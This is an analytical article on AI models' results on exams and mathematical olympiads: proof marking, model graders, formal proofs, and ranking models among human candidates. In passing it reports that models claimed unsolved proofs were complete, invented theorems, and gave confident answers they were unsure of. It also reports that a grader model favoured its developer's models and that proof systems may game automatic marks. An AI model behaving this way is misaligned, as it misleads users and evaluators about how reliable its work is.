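| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 72.5% | 95.3% | 22.8 | 2.0 |

On the Rasch scale, the gap between puzzles that are easy and hard for people is the same for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-4o. In percentage terms, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is half as large because its scores are closer to 100%, but its mistakes follow the human order of difficulty about as closely as GPT-4o's. More than half of its failures were on the 43 puzzles that no person solved, although these made up only about a fifth of the set. People and models also seem to share some causes of difficulty, since puzzles with more common words as answers were easier for both.

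This makes it less likely that the flat marks of 2024 are typical of models in general. But three people per puzzle give only a rough measure of difficulty, and guessing a Dutch word is very different from proving a theorem. The pattern is less clear in olympiad physics, where most of the models tested on PhysElite did worse on medium problems than on hard ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol still failed nearly 5% of the time on puzzles that all three people had solved, and it solved most of those that none of them could. A model like this that scores high will very likely get an easier question right, but anyone who needs every answer to be right still has to check the easy ones.

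## Does a right answer show sound reasoning?

A candidate can give the right answer to an exam question without knowing why it is right. On a multiple-choice paper, they can guess, or rule out options that fail in a simple case. On a paper without options, they can work out a few small cases and assume that the pattern continues. Most exam-derived benchmarks mark only the final answer, so a model that gets it right in one of these ways receives full credit.

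Test builders accept final answers without checking the reasoning because final answers are easy to mark. A program can compare most of them with the answer key, and a language model can mark those written in an unexpected form. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 800 answers to olympiad problems matched the key, and it agreed with human markers on 791 of them.

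A full solution takes much longer to mark than a final answer, because the marker has to follow the argument and decide whether each step is justified. Researchers give this job to mathematicians, to another model or, if the proof is in a formal language, to a program that checks every step. The extra work is worthwhile only if right answers often come with bad reasoning.

### Right answers from faulty working

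In 2023, GPT-4 often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. Arora and colleagues read a sample of 100 of its JEEBench solutions and found that 27 had the right answer, but 7 of those, about a quarter, had faulty working.

Luck could explain this. The 80 faulty solutions produced seven right answers, or 9%, and blind guessing earns about 10% of the marks on JEEBench. If luck is the whole explanation, the problem shrinks as models improve. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share r of the questions, and its faulty solutions still reach the right answer with chance g. Its score s is then:

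s = r + (1 − r)g

GPT-4 reasoned soundly on 20% of the questions and answered 8.75% of the rest correctly, which gives its score of 27%. If a model scored 95% and had the same success rate when its reasoning was faulty, it must have reasoned soundly on about 94.5% of the questions, and only one in 200 of its right answers would come from faulty working.

But g varies from question to question. It is small when a faulty argument leads to a more or less random answer, and close to 1 when the answer is easy to guess and hard to prove. Problem 5 of the 2025 US olympiad (USAMO) is an extreme case. It asks for all positive whole numbers k that make this expression a whole number for every positive whole number n:

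(C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k) / (n + 1)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When n is 2, the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. This rules out every odd k, and a few more trials suggest that every even k works. The right answer, all even numbers, takes a couple of minutes to guess. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n.

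### The 2025 US olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on that problem and the other five from the exam. No model averaged more than 0.3 out of 7 marks on problem 5.

Testing began within hours of the release of the USAMO problems in March 2025. The models were told to show every step of each proof and that a bare result would not be enough. Each model attempted each problem four times. Four former olympiad contestants marked the proofs, with two independently marking each one. The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the markers wrote their own, with part marks for real progress.

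The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 marks out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. Of the top four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the paper came out. The markers also knew more about which model had written each proof when marking these four than when marking most of the others. The later release dates and the markers' knowledge could both have raised the scores, which were low anyway.

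Calculation was a major weakness for GPT-4 on JEEBench, but most of these models handled algebra well. Instead, they called crucial steps "trivial" and skipped them, or checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited theorems that do not seem to exist, and did so in all four of its attempts at problem 6.

Petrov and colleagues blame some of the faults on training that rewards models for putting a final answer in a box. On problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that all even numbers fit the condition, but then decided that the answer had to be a single whole number and put only 2 in the box.

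The models almost always presented the problem as solved, except in two attempts where o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, so a marker can get some guidance from what they say about their own work, but a user could not get such guidance from these models' claims.

### The same models on answers and on proofs

Low marks on the USAMO could simply mean that its problems are harder than AIME's. A better comparison comes from Luong and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and built one set of olympiad problems with short answers and two sets that require proofs. They had people mark the proofs. The table gives the percentage of marks that some of the models earned:

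| Model | Short answers (400 problems) | Basic proofs (30) | Advanced proofs (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8 | 83.8 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 67.9 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

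The three sets contain different problems, so a drop in scores from left to right may only reflect difficulty. Comparing two models on the same set avoids this problem. On short answers, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost level, but o3 earned nearly twice as many marks on the basic proofs. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by more than seven points on short answers but lost by twelve on basic proofs. Ranking these models by their answer scores would have given the wrong order for proof writing.

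The large lead of Google's own models is less reliable because the company used these problem sets while developing the version it entered in the IMO.

### MathArena marks the 2025 IMO

Balunovic and colleagues marked the 2025 IMO much like the USAMO, with two judges for each proof and seven marks for each problem, but they gave the models more attempts. Each model wrote 32 proofs of a problem and then judged them in a knockout tournament, picking the better of two proofs in each match. Human judges saw only the winner. The researchers ran this process four times for each of the six problems, so GPT-5's 24 final proofs came from 768 attempts and cost more than $200.

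GPT-5 averaged 16 marks out of 42 (38%), three marks short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.3, o3 got 7.0, o4-mini 6.0, Grok 4 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1 2.9. GPT-5 came out after the olympiad, so it is the only model here that might have been trained on the problems.

One judge looked through some unfiltered proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. Much of GPT-5's score therefore came from recognising its better attempts, which GPT-4 could hardly do in 2023. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more errors, which suggests that the models were not just choosing the best-written proof.

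Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored above 90% on MathArena's four answer-only contests, within a point of each other, but on the IMO Grok 4 earned less than a third of GPT-5's marks. Many of Grok 4's first responses were little more than a final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro still invented theorems when it was stuck, though less often than on the USAMO.

### From silver to full marks at the IMO

AI companies have had better results with their own systems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 marks, one below the gold-medal threshold. They got full marks on four problems and nothing on the other two. But people had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them, far longer than contestants get.

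A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The marking differed:

- **Google DeepMind.** The IMO's own graders marked the proofs. Dawn (2025) quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score and said that the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.
- **OpenAI.** Former IMO medallists marked the proofs for the company, according to MWN Lifestyle.

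OpenAI tested its model in two sittings, as in the contestants' exam, without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on approaching IMO questions. Contestants prepare with such material too, but they can't bring it into the exam. MWN Lifestyle also reported Dolinar's caution that the IMO did not know how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone can check them, but the proofs do not show how many failed attempts came before them.

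In July 2026, models from two Chinese companies got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported that Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), each scored 42, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions to the IMO's graders within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human help during the test. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) described dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of a family of three models.

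Other models did as well, though their solutions were not officially marked. AFP reported that Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and a system from the start-up Axiom Math, and all four scored 42. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that graders accepted all 24 of the model's solutions, presumably four for each problem. The model's knowledge ends in May 2026, so it could not have learned the problems in training.

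The 24 solutions are useful evidence of reliability, unlike a single perfect paper. If they were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above about 12% with 95% confidence, but repeated attempts at one problem are not independent.

Cheaper models also reached gold. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs marked by graders who did not know which model wrote them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, for 12 cents. A year earlier, MathArena had spent about $54 on each run of GPT-5, which scored 16.

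Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test and 35 in Cline's. Each problem is worth seven marks, so the model may have failed one in Cline's test that it solved in Das's. The marking may also have differed, and readers can't tell which from the totals alone.

### How far to trust a model as a marker

Human markers are scarce and expensive, so researchers would like models to do the marking. Petrov and colleagues tried this with their USAMO proofs. They gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer. The table shows the average total out of 42 that each marker awarded, with OpenAI's models in the last four rows:

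| Author of the proofs | People | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
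| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini and Claude 3.7 were useless as markers because they gave generous marks to nearly every model. o3-mini gave its highest marks to QwQ, which had earned 1.2 marks from human markers. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human marks, but it overmarked OpenAI's models by 8.5 points on average and the others by 2.8. Bias towards models from its own developer is one possible explanation. Another is that o4-mini mistook clarity for correctness, since Petrov and colleagues found that OpenAI's models wrote especially clear proofs.

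Luong and colleagues had more success marking proofs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they also gave a correct solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, the correlation between its average marks and those of human markers was 0.96 on the basic proofs and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

These correlations overstate the marker's accuracy on any one proof, because averaging removes most of its errors. If it is typically wrong by two marks and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is wrong by only about 2/√30, or 0.4 marks. Correlation also does not reveal generous marking, since a marker that gave every proof two marks too many would have a perfect correlation of 1.

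In a harder test, models had to sort 1,000 individual proofs into four grades without seeing a correct solution or grading guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the right grade 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even when given a correct solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes missed a basic flaw in the logic or marked down a valid proof because its approach was unusual. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend using it only alongside human marking.

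The problem persists in newer models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planted errors in them, each chosen to cost a particular number of marks. This produced 48 proofs. They measured agreement between markers with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)²/49

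O_ij is the number of proofs that got mark i from one marker and j from the other, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the gap between the marks, a three-mark disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-mark one.

Two human experts grading proofs had a kappa of 0.76 and gave the same mark 58% of the time. All the models stayed below 0.70 with the marking scheme and a correct solution, and none got above 0.53 without them. Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Pro were too generous by 1.4 to 2.2 marks out of 7. DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly too strict but reached a kappa of 0.66, and with only 48 proofs, the gap between it and the experts could be due to chance. Planted errors may also be harder to spot than those a model makes naturally, because the rest of the proof is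 taken from a correct one.

To improve the weaker markers, Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair the arguments were, concentrating on the most promising marks. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 and cut its overmarking from 1.3 marks to 0.3. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not improve, and the method needs a correct solution to compare with.

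A system that uses a model's judgement to improve its own proofs may also learn to get higher marks without fixing the argument. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on a system for solving olympiad problems, recommends treating a gap between automatic and human marks as a possible sign of this.

Human markers are not perfect either. On the research-level proofs in *IMProofBench* (2025), human graders agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the end result was right, but only 66.7% of the time about whether the logic was faulty. On the 2025 USAMO, o3 averaged 9.1 marks over four attempts in Petrov and colleagues' study, but got about 22 in Luong and colleagues' study. Luck, the prompts and the marking could all have contributed to the difference.

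MathArena used both models and people to mark the 2026 USAMO. According to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, MathArena put the proofs into a uniform format, had three models mark them and took the lowest mark, and people settled the larger disagreements. The uniform format makes it harder for markers to favour a familiar style, and taking the lowest mark offsets lenient marking. GPT-5.4 got about 40 of the 42 marks, while the best model in Petrov and colleagues' study of the 2025 USAMO averaged 12.6. Given these safeguards, lenient marking is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

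### Proofs that a computer checks

A program can check a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, without a human marker. It rejects the proof if any step does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Petrov and colleagues objected in 2025 that this method is too harsh, because a tiny slip fails an otherwise good proof, and that it makes little use of models' skill with ordinary language.

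Results since then have weakened the objection. Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, takes a problem in plain language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In December 2025 it attempted the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Axiom (2026) reported that a proctor sent the problems as each part of the exam began, and that the system solved all twelve, eight of them within the exam time.

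Formal proofs are long. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's release of the proofs, lists 652 lines for the first problem. Lean checks that the proof is valid, so nobody has to read all those lines, but someone does have to check that the statement at the top matches the original problem. If the translation has changed the problem, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong statement. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, so a careless translation can make a hard claim easy or a true one false. Problems that ask for "all k" that meet a condition need another check, because a system could give the condition itself, reworded, as the answer. Checking a few lines of translation is still much easier than checking a whole proof.

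### What full marks on a proof settle

If the marking is sound, full marks show that the argument is complete and every step holds. A model can't earn them with only a guess, an elimination or an untested pattern, though any of these can produce a right answer to problem 5 of the USAMO. How the model found the argument doesn't matter. All nine correct solutions to the USAMO's geometry problem were proofs, even though they used long algebraic calculation where a contestant might look for a neat geometric idea.

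A valid proof can come from memory, however. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, earned 76.2% of the marks on the 2025 USAMO problems in Luong and colleagues' advanced set, but only 11.1% on the new problems they wrote for the set. Three of the new problems counted as zero because of technical failures, but excluding them raises the score only to about 13%. The 2026 IMO results do not have this weakness, at least for models finished before the olympiad.

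Full marks also don't show how a model behaves when it can't find a proof, because a model that solves every problem has no failures to admit. The models of early 2025 nearly always claimed success, and Anthropic's system card reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A user with a new problem and no marking scheme still has to check the proof or ask for one in Lean.

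## Can a model's mark be ranked among human candidates?

Newspapers often turn a model's exam mark into a rank. For example, Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank* ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first in JEE Advanced 2025, with 336.2 marks out of 360 against 332 for the best human candidate.

Human candidates can be ranked because they all sit the same complete paper once, with the same marking rules, time limit and tools. A claim that a model "would have ranked first" assumes that the model met these conditions too. Models seldom do, and changing one condition can change the mark greatly.

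Kimi K2 Thinking lost most of its marks on the November 2025 Korean mathematics exam because of a time limit. Tools can also replace part of the skill that an exam tests. Arora and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a basic calculator, because software such as Wolfram can directly integrate functions that a candidate has to work out.

Extra attempts also raise a model's mark, but a human candidate can hand in only one answer and has to choose it without knowing which is right. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) tested models on *mmJEE-Eval*, a benchmark of JEE Advanced questions from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5 got 83.9% of the questions right in one attempt, and 100% when it got credit if any of three attempts was right. The three-attempt percentages for all the models are multiples of 1/34, so they probably come from a small sample.

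A model's mark also depends on the form of the questions. Mukherjee and Ghosh gave 17 models the questions as screenshots. On the 2025 exam, Grok 4 Fast scored 27 out of 360, below the 74 that candidates needed to qualify. But on the Korean exam six months later, it received the questions as text and got nearly all of them right.

### GPT-4 on the 2023 paper

Arora and colleagues estimated where GPT-4 would have come among the candidates of JEE Advanced 2023. They did it in three steps:

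1. They gave GPT-4 the 65 questions without images, worth 229 of the 360 marks. It got 49.
2. They scaled this up to the whole exam: 49 × 360/229 = 77.
3. They compared 77 with the candidates' marks. The top 10% had about 97 or more and the top 20% about 70 or more, so GPT-4 would have been between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

If about as many people sat the exam as in 2026, GPT-4 would have placed roughly between 18,000th and 36,000th. Only about one candidate in ten gets a seat, so GPT-4 probably would not have got one.

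GPT-4 worked under different conditions from a human candidate. It answered each question eight times, and the 49 marks came from combining those answers. It also had no time limit, which Arora and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparison with people "slightly flawed".

### The missing diagram questions

Scaling 49 up to 77 assumes that GPT-4 would have earned the same share of the marks on the 37 questions with images as on the other questions. It doesn't matter how hard people found the image questions, because the candidates' marks already cover the whole exam.

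The missing questions were worth 131 marks, and GPT-4 would have earned 28 of them at the rate it scored on the other questions. With fewer than 21 it would have dropped out of the top 20%, and with 48 it would have reached the top 10%. Chance alone could have produced either result. If GPT-4's marks on a single question typically varied by about two, the 95% margin over 37 questions is about 24 marks either way. Its estimated total of 77 could then have been anything from 53 to 101, even if the missing questions were exactly as hard for GPT-4 as the others.

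Studies of later models suggest that questions with images can be harder or easier for a model. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, separates 2,363 questions that need their image from 185 that a model can answer from the text alone. Models got 65.8% of the first group right and did substantially better on the second.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) found the opposite at first. It used 697 questions from the American licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators. Before training on the subject, the model got 71.3% of the questions with figures right, but only 47.2% of those without. After the training, and with reference documents to consult, it got 68.4% of the questions with figures right and 82.5% of those without. The questions with figures had become the harder group, although the training had left the image-processing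 part of the model unchanged. The text questions probably depended more on specialist knowledge, which the training and the documents supplied.

Gaps of this size would move GPT-4 above or below its estimated band. If its rate on the missing questions had been 24 percentage points higher than on the others, it would have scored about 109 marks and placed in the top 10%. If the rate had been 14 points lower, it would have scored about 58 and missed the top 20%.

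GPT-4 also could not see the diagrams at the time. When Mukherjee and Ghosh removed the diagrams from the 2025 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 62.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 79.5% to 66.3%. About 30% of the questions in their benchmark need an image, so GPT-5 lost roughly half of those questions. In a real exam, the GPT-4 of early 2023 would have got its 49 marks plus any it could earn from the wording of the other questions. The 77 is an estimate of what it would have scored if it could have read diagrams as well as text.

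### When it pays to answer

Negative marking makes each question partly a decision about risk. Suppose a right answer earns g marks, a wrong one costs c, and the candidate has a chance p of being right. The average gain from answering is:

pg − (1 − p)c

If a right answer gains g marks, a wrong one loses c, and a blank scores zero, answering has a higher expected mark than leaving a blank when the probability of being right is greater than c/(g + c). On questions with one correct option, a right answer gains 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1, so the threshold is 25%. A blind guess among four options therefore has an expected mark of zero, the same as a blank.

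On questions where several options could be correct, the 2023 scheme gave 4 marks for a complete answer and took off 2 for any wrong option. If a candidate treats such a question as all or nothing, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 33%. The 2026 penalty of 1 mark lowers this threshold to 20%. Numerical answers carry no penalty, so a candidate should always enter an answer.

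The part marks for incomplete answers change the calculation. Suppose a candidate is sure that A is correct and that C and D are wrong, and thinks B is correct with probability q. Under the 2023 scheme:

- Choosing only A earns 4 marks if B is wrong and 1 if B is correct, for an average of 4 − 3q.
- Choosing A and B earns 4 marks if B is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 6q − 2.

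The two are equal when q is 2/3, so a candidate who is 60% sure of B should leave it out, even though B is probably right. With the 2026 penalty, the break-even point falls to 5/8, or 62.5%.

Arora and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could decide when to skip a question. They gave it the multiple-choice questions in JEEBench with the marking scheme and told it to answer or skip each one. Its total fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074. A candidate who skips well gives up a few marks but avoids losing more in penalties. GPT-4 earned fewer marks (404 instead of 489) and also lost more to penalties (206 instead of 181).

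They then made the decision for GPT-4 by setting thresholds on its confidence. They had it answer each question eight times and treated the share of answers that included an option as its confidence in that option. This was a reasonable guide, since confidence differed from the share of options that were right by about ten percentage points on average. They chose the thresholds that gave the most marks on questions from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on questions from 2022 and 2023.

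For questions with one correct option, the best threshold was 12.5%. This threshold never leads to a skip, because one of the four options always gets at least a quarter of the valid votes, which fits the 25% rule. For questions where several options could be correct, the best threshold was 75%, close to the two thirds in the example above.

On the 2022 and 2023 questions, GPT-4 scored 69 marks by voting without thresholds and 72 with them. With the thresholds, it gave up 7 marks but avoided 10 in penalties. Three marks is the value of a single question, so this is weak evidence that the method helps.

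### Newer models that may skip questions

Mukherjee and Ghosh used a similar method on the 2025 exam with ten answers per question. They counted GPT-5's answer to a question with one correct option, for example, only if it appeared in at least 35% of its responses. The table gives marks out of 360:

| Model | Without skipping | With skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 300 |
| GPT-5 | 291 | 295 |
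| GPT-5 Mini | 255 | 259 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 254 | 285 |
| o3 | 240 | 241 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 130 | 134 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 118 | 129 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | −21 | 5 |
| Random guessing | −46 | −7 |

Most of the stronger models gained almost nothing from skipping. It can recover at most the marks a model loses to penalties, and models that are usually right lose few. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, gaining 31 marks, though some of these may have come from combining ten answers rather than from skipping. Arora and colleagues set their thresholds on separate questions, but Mukherjee and Ghosh don't describe doing so. If they chose theirs on the 2025 exam itself, their marks with skipping are somewhat too high.

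In these experiments, researchers decided when to skip by comparing many answers, which a candidate cannot do. The gains in the table therefore do not show whether a current model that knows the penalties can decide well in a single attempt.

### JEE Advanced 2025

The mark of 336.2 that made Gemini 2.5 Pro the "topper" comes from a test by ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese company behind TikTok. According to the team's brief description in *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025), the models received the questions as images and answered each one five times. The team says it followed the JEE marking rules, with full credit for right answers and deductions for wrong ones "regardless of format". Taken literally, this would be harsher than the real scheme, which gives part marks and deducts nothing for a wrong numerical answer.

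The marks Outlook Business reported for Gemini, Claude Opus 4 (314.4) and OpenAI's o4-mini-high (308.4) are almost certainly averages over the five runs, since each is a whole number when multiplied by five. But a candidate sits the exam once, and Gemini could have scored below 332 in some runs even though its average was 4.2 marks higher, a lead worth about one question.

ByteDance Seed doesn't mention a time limit or whether the models could run code. It ranks its own model, Seed1.6-Thinking, among India's top ten, with every mathematics answer right in all five runs. The company released that model more than five weeks after the exam, so the model could have been trained on the questions, though nothing shows that it was.

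More than a million people start the process, but most sit only JEE Main. JEE Advanced admits at most the best 250,000, so Gemini's mark can be compared only with those of this smaller and much stronger group, not with the "more than a million" candidates that Outlook Business wrote it had outperformed.

In a second test on the same exam, Mukherjee and Ghosh gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 254 marks, or 285 with skipping, which is 51 to 82 marks below ByteDance's figure. o3 got 240 in their test, but 327 in one by a student at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, which would have earned fourth place according to NDTV's *IIT Kharagpur Student Trials ChatGPT o3 On JEE Advanced Mock Test*. The student told o3 to solve each question independently, without web searches, code or hints. In a first-hand account on Heltar, she writes that GPT-4 would have ranked "somewhere in the 10,000s" in 2023,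 which is close to the JEEBench estimate.

There are several possible reasons for the gap between the tests:

- **Language.** Mukherjee and Ghosh used the Hindi version of the exam as well as the English one. This doesn't explain Gemini's lower mark, because in their comparison of the two languages it was right slightly more often in Hindi.
- **Images.** Both ByteDance and Mukherjee and Ghosh used images, but the quality may have differed. Mukherjee and Ghosh also tried feeding the models text that other software had extracted from the screenshots. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 61.0% with the better of two extraction programs and to 27.4% with the other.
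- **Marking.** In a question from 2021, Mukherjee and Ghosh counted Gemini's answer of 0.162 as wrong because the key gave 0.16, although the working was correct. In the 2026 paper, JEE (Advanced) tells candidates to round or cut off numerical answers at two decimal places, so a candidate with the same working would have entered 0.16. Each such case could cost up to four marks.

Rastogi and colleagues' results on the text questions from the same exam suggest that the lower marks are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 96.8% of those questions right, compared with about 80% of all the questions in Mukherjee and Ghosh's test. But the questions with diagrams could also explain the difference.

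### A rank or a percentile

Few marks separate the best candidates in the 2026 results. JEE (Advanced) (2026) lists 330 marks for first place, 314 for sixth and 311 for tenth. If the candidate in sixth place had given one more right answer instead of a wrong one, on a question where several options could be correct, they would have gained five marks and tied for third.

Much larger differences in marks hardly affect a percentile. A candidate with 280 marks came 77th in 2026, still in the top 0.05% of those who sat both papers. The best marks in 2025 were similar, at 332 for first place and 317 for tenth. So if Gemini's true mark in 2025 was 285 rather than 336, it was far below first place but still beat well over 99% of the candidates. The evidence is therefore good enough to place Gemini in the top 1%, but not to rank it first.

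Marks from different years are not interchangeable either. Candidates needed 74 marks to qualify for the main rank list in 2025. For 2026 the organisers announced a requirement of 126 marks, then lowered it to 92. A model with 80 marks would have qualified in 2025 but not in 2026.

No one seems to have published a careful test of models on the 2026 exam that reports the number of attempts, the treatment of diagrams and the full marking scheme. The 2025 marks are the best available, but developers have since replaced the models that earned them.

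### The Gaokao in 2025 and 2026

ByteDance also gave five models the 2025 Gaokao papers from Shandong province. Two experienced markers graded the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. The models did not take the listening section of the English exam, and ByteDance gave each of them the full marks that a human candidate would have to earn.

Image quality affected the score. ByteDance had taken the papers from the internet, and some diagrams were blurred. Seed1.6-Thinking first scored 648 out of 750 in the science subjects, then 676 with clearer images in chemistry and biology.

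In June 2026, the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) ran a larger test, which it described in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Eight models took the papers used in Guangdong province. Each got the same prompt, ran at its highest reasoning setting and answered each question once, with no follow-up. Two senior teachers marked the essays and other written answers blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, shared the highest total in the physics track, 708 out of 750. Only Spark X2 scored more than 700 in the history track.

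This test was closer to a candidate's exam than most of the other tests, because the models had one attempt and people marked the written work. The markers also applied rules that matter for pupils. Qwen 3.7 Max got the highest essay mark, 57 out of 60, after losing one mark for writing too much. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on the last mathematics question for using a symbol from university mathematics. The newspaper noted that a model could lose marks for using methods from outside the syllabus even when its answer was right.

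羊城晚报 pieced the exam questions together from several versions circulating online and warned that they might not match the originals exactly. It had no complete Guangdong geography paper, so it used Shandong's. This substitution affects only the history track, since the physics-track total covers Chinese, mathematics, English, physics, chemistry and biology.

The newspaper placed the 708 among the marks of the province's "screened" students, the top scorers whose detailed results the authorities withhold. The total is clearly excellent, but because those results are not public, readers cannot look up the exact rank it would have earned.

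### The Korean CSAT of November 2026

The day after the CSAT of 19 November 2026, Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported a test of three AI tools on the new papers. They answered all 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions, including the questions for all three optional subjects. Jung checked the answers against the official key:

| Tool | English reading (28) | Mathematics (46) |
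|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid) | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity (free) | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 28 | 32 |

Claude got a perfect score on everything it attempted, reportedly in less than five minutes, though that time is its own estimate. No candidate can do better on the same questions, which avoids one problem with ranking. But Claude used Python to check its answers to two probability questions by going through every possible case, which candidates cannot do. The test also left out the listening part of the English exam, so Claude did not earn a full English mark.

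ChatGPT scored 32 out of 46, but it was right on 32 of the 34 questions it committed to and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Perplexity gave only one wrong answer and left two questions blank because it could not read a chart and a graph in the PDF files. Such caution could be sensible on an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers, but a candidate would guess if there were no penalty.

Jung wrote that the exercise was not a controlled ranking, because the settings and tool use differed. It compared a free version of ChatGPT with a paid Claude model at a high reasoning setting, so it does not show that ChatGPT is much worse at mathematics. It is better evidence that a model on sale in November 2026 could answer every question in these two parts of a new exam.

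### MathArena and the top 1%

Models can be compared with human candidates more fairly on mathematics contests that mark only final answers. AIME has no essays or listening section, and Balunovic and colleagues gave the models no tools, just as contestants have none. They also averaged the scores from the models' attempts instead of taking a vote among the answers.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
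| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of entrants | 84.4% | 66.8% |

The human figures are probably averages for the top 1%, not the lowest scores in that group. A contestant sits one AIME paper of fifteen problems, and 84.4% of fifteen is 12.7, but AIME scores are whole numbers. GPT-5 therefore scored above the average for the top 1% but below any contestant with a perfect paper. Its lead over that average is too large to be luck, since the 95% margins on its scores are about four percentage points for AIME and six for HMMT.

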